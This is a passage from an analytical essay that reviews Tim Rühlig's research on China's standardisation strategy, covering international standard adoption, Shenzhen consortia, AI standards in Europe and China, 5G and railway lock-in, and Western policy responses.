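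For 2025, the regulator reported full conversion in culture and meteorology, where little commercial advantage is at stake, but also rates above 90% in aviation, construction materials and machinery. The high rates in aviation and machinery are some evidence against the idea that China avoids international standards in important industries, but only limited evidence without knowing how many of the standards are identical. The number of new national standards rose by 56% in 2025, so if SAC was limiting that number when Rühlig wrote, it now seems to be doing so less strictly.

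If the committees are the main obstacle, the 85% target could help SAC push for reform. SAC has little power to order ministries' committees to adopt a foreign text, but a target from the Central Committee allows it to ask why they have not. This is Rühlig's hopeful reading of the target, which he takes to mean identical standards. However, the target's effect depends on the counting rules. Sheehan and colleagues advised readers to give the 85% little weight because officials can easily manipulate what counts as an international standard and as alignment. A committee under pressure could satisfy its superiors with a loosely modified text.

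### Standardising early and fast

Sheehan and colleagues read the Outline much as Rühlig does. They saw a small shift towards industry within a system that would remain state-centred, and thought that companies' larger role would strengthen that system. They were more worried than he was that the strategy might harm China itself. They quoted a Chinese official who had told Rühlig that higher standards were "a national requirement and not a matter of company decisions", and responded that a government that standardises a technology too early can lock its industry into a version that soon becomes outdated. They argued that Western companies had benefited from having several competing standards in fast-moving fields.

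The text gives some grounds for this concern. Under Article 7, key standards in some fields should stay "moderately ahead" of the industry's average level, and the 50% target encourages researchers to turn new results into standards quickly. SESEC has made the related objection that research results represent the highest level in an industry, while a standard reflects what most of its members can agree on. Early standards can help a new market form, and the harm they do depends on how detailed and binding they are. It is small for an early agreement on terms or test methods but could be large for a compulsory design.

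The authorities have since increased the pressure on committees to work quickly. On 31 December 2024, a year before the Outline's deadline, they told committees to finish voluntary national standards within 18 months and mandatory ones within 24. SESEC's *SAMR Mandates Strict Enforcement of the 24-Month National Standard Development Timeline* describes how the authorities enforce these limits. The computer system automatically freezes late projects and locks committees out of them. Extensions are limited to six months for voluntary standards and twelve for mandatory ones. The authorities also rank committees by their record and can close those that perform badly.

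Such a strict rule suggests that the Outline's target hadn't changed the committees' habits enough, though it doesn't show how long the average standard now takes. SESEC doubts that fixed limits leave enough time to reach consensus on complex questions. But the deadlines may help the 85% target, because a committee that adopts an international standard starts with a nearly finished text. If committees adopt few international standards because they want to protect jobs, the threat of closure gives them a strong reason to adopt more.

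Sheehan and colleagues also predicted that the Outline would set off a burst of activity, as officials tried to prove themselves and companies tried to win subsidies, and this has held up fairly well. In 2025, by the regulator's count, China submitted 505 proposals for international standards, 15.8% more than the year before, and led the work on 285 published ones, up 26.7%. These figures measure volume, but the Outline had promised to put quality first.

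### International consortia in Shenzhen

Article 24 also supports "professional international standard organizations" that want to settle in China. Rühlig writes that the intention was to found consortia that work in English, attract foreign companies and challenge mostly American bodies such as the IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standards. The article doesn't mention English or challenging anyone, and it would also cover a branch office of the IEEE.

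The first result was the World WLAN Application Alliance (WAA), founded in September 2022. A WLAN is a wireless local area network, such as Wi-Fi provides. SESEC described the aim as a "China-led international WLAN industry platform". The alliance held its opening meeting in Shenzhen that November. It has more than 70 members from 11 countries and regions, according to Network X's trade-fair profile, *WLAN Application Alliance*.

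In 2023, Rühlig mentioned rumours that at least five more alliances were coming, and these seem to have been accurate. According to the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's *深圳标准发展“十五五”行动计划*, the city's draft plan for standards from 2026 to 2030, six international industry and standards organisations now operate in a special zone on the border with Hong Kong. They include the WAA and alliances for short-range wireless, fixed networks, smart devices, ultra-high-definition video and computing. Together they have 2,537 members, though a company that belongs to several may be counted more than once.

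So far there is less open rivalry than Rühlig expected. The WAA signed a memorandum with the IEEE's standards association in November 2023, according to 共熵服务中心's *WAA Signed a Strategic MOU with IEEE SA and Released 2 Standards* (2023). The city's draft reports that the IEEE association has also opened a regional branch in Shenzhen. The WAA concentrates on how well wireless networks perform in places such as homes, hospitals and factories, which can complement the IEEE's work. The short-range wireless alliance is a more likely competitor, because it promotes a Chinese technology, SparkLink, for many of the same uses as Bluetooth and Wi-Fi.

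The alliances fit Rühlig's description of a state-centric system better than his fear of rivalry. Shenzhen promises them premises, staff and operating support, and encourages new ones to register in Hong Kong while working from the mainland zone. The draft plan also classifies the 246 standards they have issued as association standards, a domestic Chinese type. An alliance can therefore have foreign members and an English name and still produce standards that belong to the Chinese system. The influence of these standards abroad will depend on whether foreign manufacturers use them, which membership totals don't show.

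### Access for foreign companies

The promise to foreign companies is harder to judge than the 85% target because it has no number attached. Rühlig found in 2023 that these companies had gained from the reforms but still faced discrimination. Some procedures have improved since then. ANSI (2025), the American standards institute, listed a notice requiring a fair competition review when committees draft national standards. In July 2026 it invited its members to comment on a draft Chinese code of practice for association standards (ANSI 2026). Public consultation lets foreign firms object, but it doesn't give them a vote in the committee or a place in the informal discussions that Rühlig considers so important.

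Translation has advanced faster. Li (2026), in *2025年我国标准国际化工作成效显著*, puts the number of national standards available in foreign languages at 2,779, more than triple the earlier total. These translations help European manufacturers that sell in China, as well as Chinese contractors that build railways abroad to Chinese specifications. The Outline lists foreign construction projects as one reason to translate.

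At a meeting in Beijing in February 2026, a European Chamber representative was still raising European companies' concerns about standards, product testing and market access with Chinese officials, according to SESEC (2026). Several years of data on foreign companies' seats and votes in national committees would be better evidence than the official promise or the Chamber's complaints.

### Standards in the plan for 2026 to 2030

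China's leaders have continued to pay attention to standards. On 15 October 2025 Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council study session on using standards to improve the economy. Later that month the party published its proposals for the next five-year plan. SESEC's *12 Items Related to Standards in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* lists the relevant items, including one on common rules and standards with Belt and Road countries and one on making military and civilian standards more compatible.

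The full plan followed in March 2026. China's national standards institute found 48 provisions in it that relate to standards, on subjects from computing networks and 6G to carbon footprints and childcare. Most continue what the Outline began. However, according to ANSI, the regulator has stopped accrediting "standard-based innovative enterprises", a category that Article 26 of the Outline introduced to reward companies for their work on standards.

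The new plan calls for greater compatibility between Chinese and international standards and wider use of Chinese standards abroad. The two aims are easy to combine where the Chinese standard is identical to the international one, or where no international standard exists. Where the standards differ, as they do for some railway equipment, every project abroad that uses the Chinese version makes compatibility harder.

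## What the strategy means for AI and other emerging technologies

AI, the first of the Outline's priority technologies, suits a country that came late to standard-setting because the field had far fewer existing standards to displace than machinery or household appliances. European, American and Japanese engineers wrote the main standards for those long ago. Rühlig observes that China concentrates on new fields like this one at the ITU, including drones, lithium batteries and 5G. He told the US commission that China had proved "highly influential" in the ITU's AI work, though he gave no separate figure for AI.

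### AI standards in Europe and China

Ethical principles need standards to take effect. A guideline may say that an AI system should treat people fairly, but an engineer has to know which groups to compare, on what data, and how large a difference in error rates is acceptable. Whoever writes the standard decides much of what fairness means in practice. The EU's guidelines on AI ethics drew a wide response abroad, especially among OECD countries. But according to Rühlig, EU officials admit that Europe could fail to turn its principles into standards because it has a relatively low presence in international AI standard-setting.

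The EU has since passed the AI Act (2024), under which companies can show that they comply by following European standards. CEN-CENELEC Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) is responsible for these standards. In his testimony, Rühlig calls it "ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee 1, Subcommittee 21", confusing it with the international system, where Subcommittee 42 handles AI. The error obscures his point, because he cites the committee's agreement with the US-based IEEE as a sign that the EU does not want to shut out the United States, which only makes sense if the committee is European.

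The international committee published a standard for managing AI within organisations, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. JTC 21 has been slower. It missed the European Commission's original deadline of April 2025, and that November the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. Finishing its own standards has therefore been a more immediate problem for Europe than Chinese influence over international ones, though the same small pool of experts has to work on both European and international standards.

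China has moved faster in some areas, such as the labelling of AI-generated content, where a mandatory national standard took effect in September 2025. Companies do much of the drafting of Chinese AI standards. Zhu (2024) emphasises this in *China's approach to AI standardisation*, which calls the system "state-guided but enterprise-led". In Zhu's account, the state acts first as a catalyst, then as a supporter and later as a supervisor. This fits Rühlig's "state-centric" label but gives companies more of the initiative.

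Mattlin, Sinkkonen and Zhu write in *Strategic technology competition revisited* that, abroad, the Chinese government has promoted company-led standards around open-source software and increasingly directs its multilateral work towards developing countries. They cite its 2025 action plan for global AI governance, and think the American retreat from promoting a rules-based order has given China new openings.

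Rühlig's later writing on AI focuses more on models than on standards committees. In *Challenging US dominance*, Bômont and Rühlig (2025) discuss R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 along with its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can run and adapt it. Bômont and Rühlig expect cheaper and more open models to produce more centres of AI development, and they advise the EU to enforce strict ethical and security standards while supporting European models. By "standards" they mean requirements set by regulators. The technical work of turning those requirements into tests remains to be done, and JTC 21's delays suggest that it is harder than setting them.

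### The polar code and New IP

Two proposals from telecommunications show what Chinese coordination can and cannot achieve. Huawei led both.

The polar code corrects errors in radio signals by adding extra bits to a message, which the receiver uses to repair damage. At a 2016 meeting in Reno, engineers at 3GPP, the partnership of regional telecommunications bodies that develops mobile standards, chose the polar code for 5G's control channel, which carries the instructions that manage a connection. A Chinese academic whom Rühlig quotes recalled that almost all the Chinese companies had "coordinated tacitly" behind Huawei, and attributed this to nationalism. The victory was partial, because a rival code, LDPC, won the channel that carries users' data.

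In 2013 the state founded a 5G promotion group in which ministries, research institutes and companies could coordinate before international meetings, and in 2019 it set up a similar group for 6G. Rühlig says that state institutions help companies to coordinate but do not define their priorities. The Reno story is evidence of no more than that, since tacit support for a national champion is different from an order. He also notes that coordination works better in bodies that do not give each country one vote. At 3GPP companies take part directly, so a country with many companies can have many participants.

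"New IP" was a proposal to redesign the protocol that carries data across the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, rejected it. Its backers then took it to the ITU, where it also failed, and it later reappeared in a limited form at ETSI, the European telecommunications body. Rühlig calls this "forum shopping". CKN, the Dutch research network on China, attributes the failure at the ITU to missing technical details and to political resistance from those who feared it would threaten an open, decentralised internet.

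Coordination probably helped the polar code because the code was already a serious technical candidate. It was also a single component, which other companies could accept without giving up the rest of their designs. Adopting New IP would have required them to replace an architecture that already worked, and Chinese coordination gave them no reason to do so. China has continued its efforts at the ITU since New IP failed, and in September 2024 the ITU approved three Chinese proposals on 6G for further study, according to CKN.

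### Does China dominate?

Rühlig's answer in 2023 was that China's influence had grown a great deal but fell short of dominance. He repeated it in *China’s technological power* (2024). His main figures each measure a different thing:

| Measure | Earlier share | Later share | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO committee secretariats | 5.0% (2011) | 9.4% (2022) | How important each committee is |
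| Contributions to ITU telecommunications study groups | 28.8% (2012) | 54.4% (2021) | Whether anyone adopts the proposals |
| Standard-essential patents | About 6% for 4G (2011) | About a third for 5G (2023 testimony) | How valuable each patent is |

China held 78 ISO secretariats in May 2023 and 90 in March 2025, when CKN counted 134 for Germany and 92 for the United States. By then, China had overtaken Japan and France and almost caught up with the United States, which had held 119 about a decade before Rühlig testified.

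A secretariat is supposed to be neutral, but Rühlig cites evidence that holding one helps a country turn its proposals into standards. In 2019 and 2020, China had recommended half of the standards published by working groups with a Chinese secretariat, compared with about a quarter overall. The difference may partly arise because countries volunteer to run committees on subjects where they already have proposals. Counting secretariats also gives a committee on karst, the landscape of caves and sinkholes, the same weight as one on machinery. China held 24.1% of the secretariats in metallic materials but only 0.8% in health, environmental and medical equipment, although the Outline names health and the environment as priorities.

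The ITU figure looks most like dominance, but it is also the easiest to inflate because Chinese cities subsidise contributions. It is now five years old, and engineers write most standards for mobile networks and the internet outside the ITU. CKN explains that for mobile networks, the ITU sets requirements and approves standards that others have developed.

A better measure for 5G is the number of contributions that 3GPP accepted. According to Susann Lüdtke's slides in *Geopolitics of ICT standardisation* (Blind, Rühlig and colleagues, 2024), Huawei had made 43,753 contributions by March 2023, and 3GPP had approved 15,266 of them, or about 35%. That put Huawei ahead of its Swedish rival Ericsson. But a count of approvals gives a minor correction the same weight as a central design choice.

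Standard-essential patents show who might earn money from a standard. Anyone who makes a 5G phone has to use the patented technology, and the owners have to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Qualcomm, the American chip company, earned €5.2 billion from licensing in 2017. Chinese companies held more 5G patents than companies from any other country, but Rühlig reports that their patents scored lowest among the major 5G countries on proxies for technological relevance. These proxies also have limits. Those based on citations, for example, favour older patents. A patent count is also a poor measure of who shaped the standard, because a company can patent a small detail of a design that a competitor proposed.

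Taken together, the measures support Rühlig's answer for formal standards, but none of them covers de facto standards.

### Railways and lock-in

China's railway exports are Rühlig's main example of how de facto standards spread. A government wants a railway it cannot afford, and a Chinese state bank offers a loan on condition that a Chinese company builds the line to Chinese standards. The company installs signalling and power systems designed to work with Chinese trains. Equipment from other manufacturers does not fit, so when the operator later needs spare parts or wants to extend the line, it has to buy from China again or pay for an expensive conversion, sometimes for decades. Rühlig adds that Chinese standards often leave less room for variation than European or international ones. The railways he cites include the Abuja–Kaduna line in Nigeria and the lines from Ethiopia to Djibouti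 and from China to Laos.

Rühlig worries more about these projects than about China's secretariats because the projects create this dependence without any committee reviewing it. Some parts of a railway create more dependence than others. He lists track gauge among the relevant standards, but these three lines use the same gauge as most of Europe. Signalling, power supply and maintenance are more likely to tie the operator to Chinese suppliers.

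The political part of the argument has less support. Rühlig thinks that the mere possibility of blackmail could make a government hesitate to challenge Beijing, but he gives no case in which China threatened a railway customer. In their 2026 paper for the EUISS, he and García-Herrero point to China's 2025 export controls on rare earths as evidence that it will exploit dependence. The controls show that Beijing is willing to use such leverage, but withholding railway parts would take longer to have an effect, because a railway without new parts deteriorates gradually, while a factory without rare earths may stop within weeks. China's other railway customers would also notice if it withheld parts.

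### Do AI and smart cities work the same way?

Smart-city systems, which combine cameras, sensors and software for traffic or policing, are the closest parallel. One supplier may install the cameras, data storage and control room, and train the staff. The EUISS paper includes "safe city" systems among the projects through which Chinese innovation spreads. It also describes how Chinese companies in Africa combine telecommunications networks with cheap loans and training, then maintain and upgrade what they have built.

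Formal standards may reinforce the effect. According to a report Rühlig quotes, Chinese editors had led all the ITU's work on performance indicators for smart cities. A mayor who uses these indicators to compare cities also uses their authors' ideas about acceptable security and data sharing.

But Rühlig has little data on how far this has gone. He knew of no comprehensive study of China's role in standards for smart seaports and no proper analysis of Chinese de facto standards in Europe. Chinese companies build the projects, so it is reasonable to infer, as he does, that Chinese de facto standards spread with the exported systems. Contracts that name the required standards would be better evidence, as would the experience of cities that tried to replace a Chinese supplier's software while keeping its cameras.

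AI models fit the railway comparison less well. A company that has downloaded DeepSeek's R1 can run it on its own computers, change it and later switch to another model, and DeepSeek cannot take the copy back. Still, CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that uncritical use of Chinese open-weight models "simply substitutes one dependency for another". The warning applies mostly to the future, because users depend on Chinese developers for the next version and may have to rebuild their applications if they switch to another model. Bômont and Rühlig add that a model is likely to reflect the authoritarian setting in which its developers trained it. These drawbacks are real, but they are smaller than the difficulty of replacing a railway's signalling.

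### Four risks

Rühlig describes four kinds of danger, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The risk to supply chains follows directly from lock-in. International standards make it easier to switch suppliers, while separate Chinese and Western standards would divide the world into markets where each side's products work only at home. He presents this as a general problem with standards, which China's state-owned companies make more political.

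Rühlig reports two opposing arguments about national security. Some observers think that the developer of a technology knows its weaknesses best and could exploit them once the whole world uses it. Others reply that standard-setting works like peer review, since it is hard to hide a flaw from a rival's engineers. Rühlig does not choose between them. The second argument is stronger for a published standard, but such review offers little protection against flaws in a company's own software, which the standards committee never sees. Rühlig also worries that China openly wants its standards to serve both civilian and military purposes.

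A standard can put values at risk by making one design seem normal. Rühlig mentions that China opposed a standard that would have made Cantonese easier to type on Western keyboards, apparently because of its symbolic importance. Another example is WAPI, China's failed alternative to Wi-Fi security, which offered weaker privacy and relied on an algorithm that China would not release. WAPI also shows that an open process can stop such a proposal, but a city that buys a complete surveillance system has no comparable safeguard.

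The costs to competitiveness are easier to see. Companies whose technology is not chosen for a standard have to pay royalties and redesign their products. Rühlig objects less to Chinese companies' success than to the subsidies behind it and to Chinese courts' attempts to control the price of patents. China's supreme court has threatened companies with heavy penalties if they take patent disputes to courts outside China.

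### Responding without copying China

If Western governments do nothing about these risks, state-backed Chinese companies may gain influence at their expense. But if they direct their own companies or push Chinese ones out, they could damage the private system that has served them well and encourage China to build rival standards bodies. Rühlig approves of Washington's decision to withdraw an order that could have deterred American companies from working on standards alongside sanctioned Chinese ones. He thinks the order would have made the affected bodies less relevant and moved the work elsewhere.

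His 2023 advice combines continued cooperation with China and closer coordination between Europe and the United States. The main proposals were:

- Western infrastructure loans should require international standards, so that poorer countries have an alternative to Chinese ones.
- Governments should keep a register of standards projects that matter for security, and send more of their own experts to the relevant committees.
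- Standards bodies should treat human rights as a criterion in sensitive fields such as AI, with public money to help civil society groups take part.
- Europe and the United States should fund strategic standards work and insist that China give foreign companies fair access to its committees.

Advocates of a harder line can object that cooperation gives sanctioned companies a vote and a good reputation. Rühlig cites a report on Chinese participants in standard-setting whom the United States had sanctioned for military ties or for facilitating human rights violations. His case for cooperation is convincing for 5G, where a standard written without Huawei would lack its largest contributor. It is weaker for facial recognition, where democratic governments may prefer no shared standard to one that makes ethnic profiling easier. His advice would be clearer if he specified which violations should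 end cooperation, and in which fields.

The opposite objection is that his proposals already involve the state too much. ECFR's *The tech standards that shape the future* advises Europeans to avoid escalation and set up a platform to monitor developments, which would require less official involvement. Industry has similar worries. A European business representative told Daniel Fuchs, whose interviews appear in Blind and colleagues, that "the main issue is not to break the whole system". Rühlig replies that companies cannot be expected to defend national security or human rights on their own. This justifies some public experts, but his criteria for public funding, which include relevance to several industries and to regulation, would cover most digital standards.

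Another difficulty, Fuchs argues, is that the existing system is less open than its defenders suggest. Companies and experts from rich countries hold most of the leadership posts at ISO and the IEC, and he calls the result an "exclusive club". A government in Africa or Southeast Asia may see little reason to protect such a system from China, particularly if China is offering it a loan. Rühlig's proposal on infrastructure finance addresses this problem better than his other proposals, if the money is available.

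His more recent advice relies less on Washington and more on European bargaining power. In the EUISS paper, he and García-Herrero urge the EU to attach conditions to China's access to European markets and high-technology investment while China still needs them. They recommend more money for European infrastructure projects abroad and procurement rules that ban reliance on a single supplier for key technologies. These measures address lock-in more directly than another seat on an ISO committee would. They are also riskier than the 2023 proposals, and Rühlig and García-Herrero expect China to retaliate.
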